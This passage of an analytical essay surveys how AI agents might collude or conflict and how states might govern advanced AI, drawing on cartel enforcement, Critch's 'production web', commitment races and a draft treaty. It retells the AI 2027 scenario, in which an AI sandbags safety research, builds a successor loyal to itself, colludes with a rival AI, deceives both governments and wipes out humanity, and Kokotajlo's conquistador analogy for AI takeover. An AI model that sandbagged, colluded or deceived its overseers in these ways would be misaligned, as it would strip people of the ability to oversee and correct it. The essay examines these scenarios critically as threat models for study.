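Competition alone doesn't stop companies from colluding. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion for coordinating prices over many years. A reader of Hanson's post on law similarly said that any law people share with robots must include effective ways to prevent the centralisation of power. Idowu and colleagues sort the tools used against cartels into market design, monitoring, governance, sanctions and leniency, and consider how each would apply to AI agents.

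Market design makes collusion harder to begin with. In an open auction, cartel members can see when one of them breaks the agreement and immediately punish it by bidding against it. With sealed bids, a member can undercut the others and win the contract before they find out. New competitors also make collusion harder. The three French mobile phone companies avoided offering cheap plans until Free Mobile entered the market in 2012 and forced them to respond with low-cost brands.

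For AI agents, the equivalents are limits on what they can tell each other and observe about each other, and a changing mix of agents built on different models. These are close to Drexler's conditions. But agents that can't communicate freely can't cooperate as well on useful work, and an agent that knows about a plot may find it harder to report it.

**Monitoring** means looking for signs of collusion. Authorities already use statistical tests to find suspicious patterns in bids for public contracts. AI agents should be easier to monitor in one respect, because they leave detailed records of their messages and actions. But coordination is hard to tell from similarity. Two agents with the same training may charge the same price without coordinating, and in a new kind of work nobody may know what honest competition would look like. A related difficulty is separating harmful collusion from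 useful cooperation, which Idowu and colleagues call the boundary problem.

**Governance** means rules about who makes decisions and who checks them. Some authorities make bidders sign a statement that they haven't consulted their competitors, which makes it easier to prosecute those who lied. Many regulators also rotate their staff so that nobody gets too close to the companies they oversee. For AI, the paper recommends that the team that profits from an agent's performance not set the standards for detecting collusion, that outsiders review the system, and that people have the power to shut it down. But it notes that people can't review millions of interactions a day themselves.

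Sanctions are meant to make collusion unprofitable. If a cartel earns a company 10 points and the authorities have a 20% chance of catching it, the fine must exceed 50 points to deter a company that cares only about profit. With AI agents, the authorities might detect the collusion but not know which agent, or which part of its training, was responsible. If they could identify what was responsible in only half of the cases they detected, the chance of punishment would fall to 10% and the fine would have to exceed 100 points.

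Developers can penalize an AI agent by lowering its score in training, taking away some of its tools or excluding it from a platform. In one simulation that Idowu and colleagues describe, pricing programs learned to collude, but colluded much less as the penalty for charging above the market average rose. Later evidence on AI agents and enforced rules is more varied.

Exclusion works on companies because they can't easily change their identity. The World Bank barred the construction company Colas Madagascar from its projects for two years over collusive and fraudulent practices. If a platform barred an AI model, the model's developer might release a slightly altered version and claim that it was new. Punishing the developer would avoid this problem and fits Hanson's confidence in liability. But Idowu and colleagues worry about unfairly penalising organisations for behaviour that they never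 programmed.

### Why an informer would talk

**Leniency** gives each member of a cartel a reason to report the others. MAN, one of the truck makers, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing the cartel to the European Commission.

Suppose two companies are in a cartel. The first to report it pays no fine but loses 15 points in profits, while a company that is caught loses 100 points. If the authorities have a 20% chance of discovering the cartel without help, staying silent costs a company 20 points on average even if its partner never reports, so reporting is cheaper. If the chance is only 10%, silence costs 10 points on average, and a company that trusts its partner will keep quiet. The offer of immunity therefore works best when the authorities have a fair chance of catching the cartel anyway.

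Idowu and colleagues describe a version for pricing programs, proposed by Banerjee in 2023. A regulator promises to make up the lost revenue of the first program that cuts its price, but only if the others punish it by cutting theirs. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma from earlier, a player who cheated got 5 points immediately and 1 in every later round. If the regulator raises each 1 to 3, cheating is worth 5 + 3δ/(1 − δ), which is always 2 points more than the 3/(1 − δ) from cooperating, so even patient players do better by cheating. In theory the regulator never has to pay, because every program predicts that the others will cut their prices and so cuts its own.

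This works on programs that pursue revenue. Informing on a plot against humanity is harder to reward. An AI agent might make false reports, or its evidence might be too obscure for people to check. It might also have nothing to report, because it learned a collusive habit in training without knowing it in the ordinary sense. Idowu and colleagues also warn that an agent might keep quiet to avoid being excluded from profitable cooperation later.

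The reward must also be something the agent wants and people can credibly promise. Immunity from deletion means little to a system that cares only about the question in front of it, although such a system has less reason to join a long-term plot. A system with plans for the distant future might value immunity highly, but only if it trusted the promise. MAN could rely on a published leniency policy and on courts that would hear its complaint if the Commission broke its word. AI systems currently have no such protection, and whether people could bind themselves to a bargain with one is a separate problem.

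## The view that conflict among AI systems is the greater danger

Hanson trusts competition between suppliers to keep AI systems useful to people. The AI researcher Andrew Critch thinks the same competition could push people out of the economy and eventually kill them, even if no AI system plots against anyone. Researchers who share his worry are more afraid that AI systems will fail to agree when people need them to than that they will agree too easily.

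### Companies that stop needing people

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells the story of a "production web." The story begins with software that studies a company's finances, work and staff relations and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all of their work, including settling disputes between employees. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through almost every industry.

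The automated companies negotiate faster than the others and increasingly trade among themselves. Soon the builders, utilities, materials suppliers and robot factories can meet all of each other's needs. One company automates engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, most of these companies have replaced their human workers, who receive generous retirement packages.

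At first people do very well, because goods are cheap and plentiful. But the companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so regulators lose the payment records they relied on. The courts can't help much either, because antitrust cases depend on showing harm to consumers, and consumers are getting bargains. By the time people are sure that the companies aren't pursuing human welfare, they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut down their well-defended facilities. The companies no longer have to please anyone, and they gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

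Critch then changes the details, but the ending is the same each time. In one version the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate and keep up, and regulators demand detailed reports, but companies move to countries with looser rules until the stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. He compares this to a group of people walking to a restaurant, who will still get there if one of them wanders off or somebody else takes the lead. Fixing or shutting down one company's AI system would not be enough, because a competitor would take that company's place. He therefore wants both to reduce the competitive pressure and to give AI systems a strong preference against pushing people aside.

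### Whether obedient systems could cause this

Readers asked why a company whose AI system really served its shareholders would let them suffocate. Such a company could automate and grow as fast as its rivals, then spend the proceeds on what its owners wanted, including breathable air. Its AI system would also have good reason to warn the board. The objection succeeds against the story as Critch first told it, because he describes the companies' true objectives as opaque results of training for productivity. That makes the systems misaligned in the ordinary sense, even though they don't plot.

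In his replies, Critch described a race between company boards. At first, an automated chief executive regularly checks its decisions with its board. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to skip them, even if it warns that its decisions will fit the board's wishes less well. The boards, whose AI systems do as they are told, are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each would like all the others to keep their meetings, but none wants to be the only one that does.

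The danger depends on how much looking after people slows a company's growth. Suppose two companies start at the same size and the careful one grows by 5% a year. If ignoring people lets the other grow by 5.1%, it will take more than 700 years to become twice as large as the careful one. At 10%, it will take about 15 years. One critic thought preserving human values would be a very small disadvantage, even over cosmological time. Critch agreed about the long run but expected companies that only want to grow to have a much bigger advantage early on, when they compete with companies that still stop to consult people.

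Another reader suggested that if each AI system served its owner well, the owners could ask their systems to work out how to cooperate. That might work if the companies could negotiate freely, but Critch points to antitrust law as one obstacle to an agreement between boards. An agreement among rivals to slow down may look much like an agreement to cut output and raise prices.

The systems in these stories can cooperate. In a faster version, three automated organisations build factories that build more factories, and divide the Earth into three sectors to avoid fighting over it. Critch expects AI systems to reach agreements on simple aims such as production but not on more complicated human values. People could therefore suffer from the systems' cooperation on production and, at the same time, from their failure to cooperate on human values.

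### Threats and promises made too early

Jesse Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, is concerned with more direct conflict. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) sets out a research agenda for preventing conflict between AI systems powerful enough to affect the long-run course of civilisation, drawing on international relations, game theory, behavioural economics and machine learning. Like Fearon, Clifton takes commitment problems between states seriously. An AI system negotiating for a state would face the same problems, however loyal it was.

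While the agenda mainly proposes research, Hammond and colleagues say more about how such conflicts could start. One of their examples is ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Some victims refuse because they doubt the criminal will unlock the files. An AI agent that could bind itself to unlock them after payment would collect more ransoms. Similarly, a state with AI-controlled weapons might make believable threats tied to complicated demands.

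The ability to make binding commitments can also lead to a commitment race, in which each side tries to commit itself before the other does. Suppose two AI agents are dividing 100 points for rival principals, and a fight would leave each side with only 10. If both stay flexible, they split the points equally. If one binds itself to fight unless it gets 80, the other does best to accept 20. But if both bind themselves before seeing what the other has done, they fight:

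| | Other commits | Other stays flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **Commit** | 10, 10 | 80, 20 |
| **Stay flexible** | 20, 80 | 50, 50 |

If an agent thinks the other will commit with probability s, committing is worth 10s + 80(1 − s) and staying flexible is worth 20s + 50(1 − s), so committing is better when s is below 0.75. If each agent commits with probability 0.75, neither can gain by changing its behaviour, and they fight 0.75² of the time, or about 56%. Each can then expect only 27.5 points, although both could have had 50 by staying flexible. This happens even though neither agent has misunderstood its principal or reasoned incorrectly.

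In practice there would also be mistakes. A threat is more believable if nobody can stop the system from carrying it out, so people who want to deter a rival have a reason to remove their own ability to intervene. Even when they keep that ability, they may not use it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. The operators had a minute to override it but trusted the system.

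Critch imagines a "flash war" between two countries that each have a system for detecting attacks and a policy of responding with total annihilation. One system malfunctions and everyone dies. In a second version, people decide whether to retaliate, but they have public orders to act on the system's warnings, so the result is the same. More reliable detectors would make this less likely, but the risk would remain as long as each country relied on a threat to destroy the other.

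### Sensible agents in unstable groups

AI agents can also cause harm together when none of them has made a threat or wants conflict. Hammond and colleagues describe several ways this can happen. One is selection, because developers and customers decide which agents to keep, copy or replace. Suppose an agent can give up 1 point to make a rival lose 3. A developer who judges each agent by its own score will discourage this, but one who ranks agents against each other will reward it, because the agent gains 2 points on its rival. If this happens often enough, the surviving agents will be the spiteful ones, even though nobody set out to select for spite.

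The report describes an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024) in which language models played a repeated cooperation game and successful strategies passed to the next generation. Groups of Anthropic's Claude cooperated about 80–90% of the time throughout. Groups of OpenAI's GPT-4 started around 70% and declined, while groups of Google's Gemini often stayed below 60%. The models had similar abilities, so ability alone didn't determine whether cooperation lasted. The ranking doesn't mean much now because these models are old.

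Another cause is feedback between agents that react to each other. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon raised the price of a biology textbook to $24 million. Rules that look reasonable separately could do this. Suppose one seller always charges 1% less than its competitor, while the competitor relies on its better reputation and charges 30% more than the first seller. Each round of changes multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.3 = 1.287, so a $100 book would cost about $30 million after 50 rounds.

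Feedback between automated systems can be expensive in financial markets. On 6 May 2010 the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, and trading volume was almost eight times what it had been at the same time the day before. Later studies concluded that high-frequency trading programs, which trade much faster than people can, did not cause this "flash crash" but contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market. A temporary halt to trading gave people time to react. Hammond and colleagues suggest similar automatic pauses for other groups of AI agents, though it would be harder to pause agents that were running a power grid or fighting a battle.

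Errors can also build up as they pass through a network. The report's researchers had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles and asked it factual questions about each version. It answered about 96% correctly at first and fewer than 60% by the eighth rewrite. Each rewrite lost only about 6% of the remaining correct answers, which someone checking a single rewrite might think acceptable.

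If many agents run on the same few models, one flaw can also affect them all at once. Trading agents, for example, might all sell at the same time because they interpret a signal the same way. More varied models would reduce this risk, as well as the risk of collusion. But agents with different training can misread each other, like the models in the emergency-vehicle experiment that pulled over to opposite sides.

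Developers won't find these problems if they only test agents one at a time. Hammond and colleagues therefore argue that making each AI agent serve its principal is not enough for safety, and that developers should test agents in groups. Governments have begun to consider this too. *Risks and controls for multi agent systems report* (2026), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, has a separate section on failures that occur when general-purpose agents interact.

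### Building agents that can cooperate

If the danger is that AI agents will fail to cooperate, an obvious remedy is to make them better at it. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed a field of research to help AI agents understand what others want and believe, communicate despite mistrust, make commitments that others can rely on, and take part in institutions such as norms, contracts and courts.

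One of their examples is a self-driving car that needs to cross several lanes of busy traffic. Another car might let it in, but only if it commits to moving on instead of staying in that lane. Both would benefit from a way to make that promise believable, such as a reputation that a broken promise would damage, a trusted third party, an enforceable contract or hardware that others can verify.

A conditional promise can also solve the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose one player binds itself to cooperate if and only if the other does. The other player can no longer get 5 points by defecting. It gets 3 points for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it cooperates. Critch's company boards could use the same kind of promise to keep their meetings, if each board could check that the others were keeping theirs and the law allowed the agreement.

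### The same skills in a plot

The main objection is that agents could use these skills against people too. In the earlier example of two AI systems planning to seize control, people made betrayal attractive by offering an informer more than the 20 points it would get from the plot. But if one system could bind itself to join if and only if the other did, the other couldn't betray a partner that had already joined, and would have to choose between 20 points from the plot and 5 from serving people. The same promise that helps two honest players would make the reward for informing useless.

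Dafoe and colleagues raise this problem themselves. They note that cryptocurrencies, dark-web markets and their reputation systems help criminals cooperate, and that a country whose people cooperate better may become more dangerous to its rivals. They also say that research on cooperation may improve the ability to deceive and coerce. It may be hard to separate that ability from the ability to cooperate, because cooperation often depends on punishing those who cheat.

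They answer that researchers should study these harms along with the benefits and look for ways to prevent them. They point out that societies already encourage cooperation in general while forbidding particular kinds, such as students sharing exam answers or companies fixing prices. This is a reasonable model for AI agents if people can tell which kind of cooperation they are looking at and enforce the rules, but it doesn't help much if the agents can hide their agreements.

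*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) gives the more optimistic answer that cooperative AI systems could act together to restrain selfish, misaligned or power-seeking ones. This would work only if enough of the cooperative systems cared about people and had the power to act. If most of them were misaligned, better cooperation would help them restrain the few that cared about people.

Giving agents a disposition to cooperate might be safer than making them better at bargaining. Hammond and colleagues mention experiments in which agents cooperated more when they gave more weight to future rewards or were averse to unequal outcomes. But patience, like promises, can also support collusion, since a patient member of a cartel has more reason to keep to the agreement. Aversion to inequality would discourage collusion only if the agent counted people outside the group. Two pricing agents that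 were fair only to each other could still overcharge customers and share the profits.

Hammond and colleagues accept that nobody can completely separate the good uses of commitment from the bad. They would limit which promises AI agents can make and where, keep people in control of the most dangerous decisions, and look for ways to build trust that are less useful for threats. For example, if each agent had a permanent identity, others could learn whether it kept its word. An agent could also build a reputation for carrying out threats, but it would have to accept whatever it lost by carrying them out and escape punishment afterwards. Reputation therefore works better against extortion than against collusion, because colluding agents don't need to threaten anyone and can gain from each agreement they keep.

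## The case for agreement between states before more capable AI is built

Many people who fear that AI systems will conspire against humans, and many who fear that they will fight one another, want states, above all the United States and China, to agree on limits before anyone builds much more capable AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out that a halt would also reduce the risks of misuse, mass unemployment and war. Governments could therefore support a halt without agreeing on which danger is worst.

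### What rivalry costs

Rivalry leaves less time for safety work. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused without restraining anyone else, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Scher and colleagues' proposal allows for a halt lasting decades, because nobody knows how long it would take to make superintelligence safe. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) expect that racing states would also move resources from controlling AI to making it more capable.

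A state that stops a misbehaving system falls behind one that doesn't. Suppose leaders find signs that their best AI system is misaligned. To them, carrying on is worth 100 points if the system is safe and 0 if it isn't, and stopping while a rival carries on is worth 40. They should then stop only if they think the chance of misalignment is above 60%. But if the rival would stop too, and stopping together is worth 90 points, they should stop once the chance is above 10%. Leaders could therefore justify stopping on weaker evidence if their rival would also stop.

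States that keep their AI projects secret also fail to warn each other when something goes wrong. In AI 2027 (2025), a fictional scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, an American company promises to show its models to Britain's AI safety institute before deployment, but defines deployment as release outside the company. The British therefore know nothing about the systems it uses internally. America's allies learn only from a memo leaked to a newspaper that one of these systems may be working against its developers. The scenario illustrates how secrecy could delay a warning, but it doesn't show that an earlier warning would have changed anyone's policy. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let a joint technical body pause a whole class of training runs if one of them produced worrying behaviour.

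Finally, AI systems could play one state against another. In the scenario, American intelligence agencies worry that a rogue system might escape and ally with a foreign adversary for protection.

### The bargain in AI 2027

In the story, an American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. By September 2027 it is running 300,000 copies of a system called Agent-4, and it makes about a year's worth of ordinary progress in algorithms every week. An older system finds that copies of Agent-4 get better at some safety research when it adds random noise to them, as if they had been doing the work badly on purpose. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4, but the evidence is circumstantial and the Chinese developer DeepCent is only two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it.

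Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, whose goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. DeepCent falls three months behind. China's leader, who has also heard frightening warnings about misalignment from his own experts, offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the American president, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees with them.

Early in 2028 the Chinese system DeepCent-2 recognises what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same. The two have different goals, but they agree to support each other's interests against humans. Agent-5 persuades American commanders that China is building terrifying new weapons, while the Chinese systems make the same argument in Beijing about the United States. Both governments let AI run their military build-ups and set up special economic zones for the new factories. By the end of the year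 the zones produce a million robots a month.

In 2029 the two governments negotiate a peace with help from their AI systems. Each country will replace its system with a joint successor called Consensus-1, which the two systems design together and which is supposed to want both countries to flourish. International monitors watch as America installs it. The deal is actually a compromise between the goals of the two AI systems, neither of which cares about people. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 decides that humans are in the way and kills almost all of them with biological weapons.

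Ruthenis also suggested that AI systems could combine through a joint successor. AI 2027 adds that replacing the existing systems gradually would deter either side from cheating. If one side broke the deal when the replacement was 30% complete, it would have to fight the 30% of its own machines already running the successor, as well as everything the other side had.

In the scenario, rivalry persuades the Americans to keep using a suspect system and gives both countries' systems an excuse to ask for weapons. But AI 2027 acknowledges that its account of events after the committee's vote is a guess at the strategy of systems more capable than people. Agent-5 is also on its way to controlling the American government before the two systems make their bargain, so it might not have needed the Chinese system's help. The scenario is a better argument for the treaty that China offers in 2027 than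 for any treaty in 2029, because by then neither government can negotiate without the systems that the treaty would cover.

A treaty between states might not be enough if the race between companies within one country is just as close. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes the scenario so that OpenBrain has two strong competitors only a month behind it. A government in that position would have to restrain its own companies as well as reach an agreement with other states.

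### Conquistadors and their allies

Kokotajlo, who led the work on AI 2027, has long argued that a small force can conquer a much larger one by exploiting its divisions. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he again compares AI to the Spanish and Portuguese conquerors of the 16th century, arguing that an AI system could take over the world without being stronger than everyone else combined.

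When Hernán Cortés made his final attack on the Aztec capital in 1521, he had only about 1,000 Spanish troops, alongside 80,000 to 200,000 native allies. Many city-states stayed loyal to the Aztecs, but Tlaxcala, which had already been thinking about rebelling, sheltered Cortés and joined him. The Spanish later broke their treaties with their allies and ruled them too. Kokotajlo concludes that we should imagine people with AI advisers fighting other people, and the advisers ending up in charge, rather than robots fighting humanity.

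Critics replied that smallpox was a large part of why the Aztecs fell, because it killed huge numbers of people and wrecked their chain of command. Kokotajlo answered that disease didn't help Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal at about the same time. He has since read more history and says his overall opinion hasn't changed. But there are also counterexamples, such as Japan, which faced much stronger Western powers in the 1850s and modernised its army and economy without being conquered.

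The analogy shows that rivals may strengthen a newcomer because each finds it useful against the other. An agreement between states would have to weaken that motive. Tlaxcala had good reasons to fear the Aztecs, and a promise to ignore the Spanish would not have removed those reasons. The analogy can't show how likely an AI takeover is, because it starts from conquests that are famous for succeeding. It also can't show that AI systems would want to conquer anyone, or that people would fail to switch off computers they own.

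### Why winning the race might not be safe

Governments might accept all this and still think they must not let a rival win. Katzke and Futerman try to answer these governments on their own terms, by assuming that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. They argue that racing would then be extremely dangerous.

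If one state's superintelligence could disable a rival's nuclear deterrent, the rival would have a strong reason to attack that state's data centres before the system was finished. Secrecy doesn't remove this danger, because a rival that can't steal the research has more reason to attack. If its spies can steal the research, the rival keeps up and the first state gains nothing by racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan, which produces most of the world's AI chips, more likely to turn into war.

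A state that avoided war might still lose control of its system. For AI to give a state a decisive military advantage, it would have to improve so quickly that rivals couldn't catch up or intervene in time. That would also leave researchers very little time to work out how to control it. A system that could defeat every foreign army could also defeat the army of the state that built it.

Even if the system obeyed its controllers, it would give them the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup much more likely to succeed. Winning the race might therefore destroy American democracy, which the race was supposed to protect.

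They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. With their numbers, the payoffs are these, the first state's given first:

| | Other holds back | Other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **Race** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

(The paper prints the 0, 2 and the 2, 0 the other way round, which doesn't fit its description of the game.)

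If one state thinks the other will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better when p is above 1/9, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think verification could work even if it is far from perfect.

But the result depends on winning alone being worth 2 points. If it were worth 12, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman rule this out by assuming that states mainly want to survive and that racing threatens their survival. A government that wanted to dominate the world, or was sure that it could control its own system, would see different payoffs.

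In another example, a cautious US government would race. It thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the US doesn't. It considers both outcomes equally bad, so it builds. If an agreement reduced the chance of China building it to 5%, the US government would do better to hold back.

### A draft treaty

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute would limit AI training for everyone. Developers could not use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train a model, although the Chinese company DeepSeek had already used about three times as many for a model near the state of the art in August 2025. They could train existing models further with up to 10²³ operations. Any training run above 10²² operations would need written approval from American and Chinese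 inspectors on site. People could keep using current AI, and the agreement would allow exceptions for things like self-driving cars and medical technology.

To enforce these limits, the treaty would require anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 in total in 2025) to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations, so a secret run of 10²⁴ operations on a cluster that size would take almost two years.

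The treaty would also ban research on better ways to train general AI. Its drafters seem to like this part least, but they think the other limits would fail without it. Better algorithms have been cutting the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the computing needed falls by a factor of 100 in a little over four years. A training run small enough to need no approval could then produce an AI that would once have required 10²⁴ operations, an amount the treaty bans.

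The United States and China would have to join, and would initially be the only members of the governing council. The drafters expect most other countries to follow because of their influence, the offer of security and access to AI, and, if necessary, sanctions. Taiwan could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

Countries outside the treaty would be unable to buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the work. Members would have to help with, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures of this kind against outsiders. A dispute process is supposed to prevent unnecessary action, but any unauthorised training above the limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence.

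The drafters concede that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign. They suggest starting with confidence-building measures and working up to the full treaty.

### Slowing down and stopping

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies made a milder request in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. As thezvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories want the ability to slow down later and are not asking for a slowdown now.

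Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, went further in September, calling in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that "risk prevention has time to keep up." He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Under his plan, as described in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, companies would give outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Training would continue throughout.

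Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips out of China so that America keeps its lead during a slowdown. Under the draft treaty, the United States would give up that lead. If the six-month estimate is right, slowing down alone for even one of Amodei's extra years would let China overtake the United States, unless the chip restrictions lengthened the American lead. But those restrictions make it harder to persuade China that the offer is sincere. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

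President Trump also rejected a slowdown. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* attributes his rejection to fear of losing ground to China, which an agreement might relieve. But Alberto also quotes him as saying "whoever wins AI wins." If he means it, he sees the race as a prisoner's dilemma rather than a trust dilemma.

Amodei (November 2026) stressed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risks depends on the choices of AI's developers and the societies that govern it, but he considered stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable." Lifland (2026) replied for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than America's lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. He wants to pause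 AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing. thezvi complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is itself racing to superintelligence and so encourages others to do the same.

*US China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* suggests a compromise between these positions, in which a treaty would limit development only when serious threats such as loss of control get too near, since nobody knows when that will be. Such a treaty might be easier for governments to sign. Scher and colleagues answer that nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, so the treaty might limit development too late.

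### Cheats and inspectors

A treaty can deter even dishonest states from cheating if they are likely enough to be caught, despite the common objection that treaties bind only the honest. Suppose holding back together is worth 10 points to a state and winning by secret cheating is worth 12. If the other side catches the cheating in time, both go back to racing, which is worth 1 point. If the chance of being caught in time is d, cheating is worth 12 − 11d points on average, so a state does better by complying when d is above 18%. If winning were worth 100 points, d would have to be above 91%. Imperfect inspections can therefore deter a state that sees little to gain from winning, but may not deter one that expects winning to give it control of the world.

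Scher and colleagues expect each government to check the other through inspections and with its own spies and satellites, and they admit that a secret state project could still defeat the treaty they drafted. Leaving existing chips in use adds to the risk, because a country that broke the treaty openly would already have the machines it needed. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could give other countries time to intervene, since rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues rejected this option because they wanted people to keep the benefits of current AI.

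Katzke and Futerman doubt that states would need military enforcement, since the fear of starting a race and a war might be enough to deter cheating. This would work only if a state considering cheating also feared those outcomes.

The other objection is that a joint authority could abuse its power. The treaty would put computing power in a limited number of monitored places and track perhaps tens of thousands of researchers whose work could lead to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could misuse these measures. They reply that having no treaty would be worse, because perhaps one to ten people would end up controlling the most powerful technology in history.

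The draft does limit the authority. The technical body's director can make urgent changes to the rules, but they lapse after 30 days unless the council approves them. Either the United States or China can veto the body's decisions, and the two can jointly dismiss the director. These safeguards mainly protect the two governments from each other. A researcher in China or a company in Brazil would have no vote on the council, and the vetoes wouldn't help if both governments wanted to misuse the monitoring. Since changes need both members' consent, either could also keep the limits in place after the danger had passed. The draft also mentions narrow legal powers and transparency as protections, but leaves most of the details to later negotiation.

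## The case for a national lead, for deterrence, and for ordinary regulation

Some people who take these dangers seriously don't want to wait for a treaty, because they doubt that rival states would sign one or keep it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, calls the hope for such a treaty "fanciful" in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wants the United States and its democratic allies to get well ahead of China and use the extra time to make superintelligence safe.

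### How a lead could buy time

Aschenbrenner's case against a treaty depends on how much a country could gain by cheating. Arms control in the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of nuclear weapons each, so a secret programme to build more would not have helped either side much. If both had given up all their weapons, the first to rebuild a few would have had enormous power over the other. He thinks a halt in AI would be like total disarmament, because a few months of secret work might put the cheating country permanently ahead. He also expects governments to take the dangers seriously only once they see how powerful AI is, when they will also see what they could lose by coming second.

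Aschenbrenner illustrates that loss with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten years of progress per year, a state two years ahead in AI would be about 20 years ahead in weapons. He thinks such a state might even find and destroy a rival's nuclear submarines before they could fire.

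A lead would also help with safety. Aschenbrenner says researchers may have to delay for six months at a critical moment to make sure they can control their systems. A country with a two-month lead would then fall four months behind, while one with a two-year lead would still be 18 months ahead. He calls such a delay "cashing in" part of the lead. Under his plan, once America is clearly going to win, it would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous AI.

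Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) makes a similar argument. It warns that a close race would push companies to release models without proper safety tests and make governments reluctant to regulate them. The company thinks that the United States could have a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, and that safety talks with China would go best from that position.

But a lead makes AI safer only if whoever holds it is willing to give up part of it. A government that fears coming second may think even an 18-month lead is too short. Close competition between domestic companies could also undo the benefit.

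The deal at the end is harder to defend. Suppose China's leaders value it at 40 points if America keeps its word and at 0 if it doesn't, while attacking American data centres is worth 16 points to them on average, after allowing for failure and the risk of war. They should take the deal only if they think America is more than 40% likely to keep its word, and by then nobody could force it to. This is Fearon's commitment problem again. Aschenbrenner admits in a footnote that states will have "a big incentive" to disable each other's computing clusters before one of them gets far ahead. China could trust an earlier offer more, because it could still respond if America broke its promise.

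*Against Aschenbrenner*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that his account helps create the race he claims to describe. It draws on research by Nathan Sears, who found that 20th-century governments failed to eliminate threats to all of humanity because they treated these threats as matters of national security. The objection is strongest if China was not already racing, and Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that its government had not yet recognized what AI could become.

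### The American government's position

President Trump also wants America to stay ahead in AI. On 19 November 2026 he told the leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). "SI" stands for superintelligence, which his administration uses to mean AI in general. He called the technology "almost completely good" and said its "bad elements" needed very careful management.

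Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), an agency report based on notes from the White House press pool, says Trump opposed "robust" regulation, which would include strict rules at home. Several other outlets report the word as "globalist", which fits his repeated rejection of international governance, as Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) notes.

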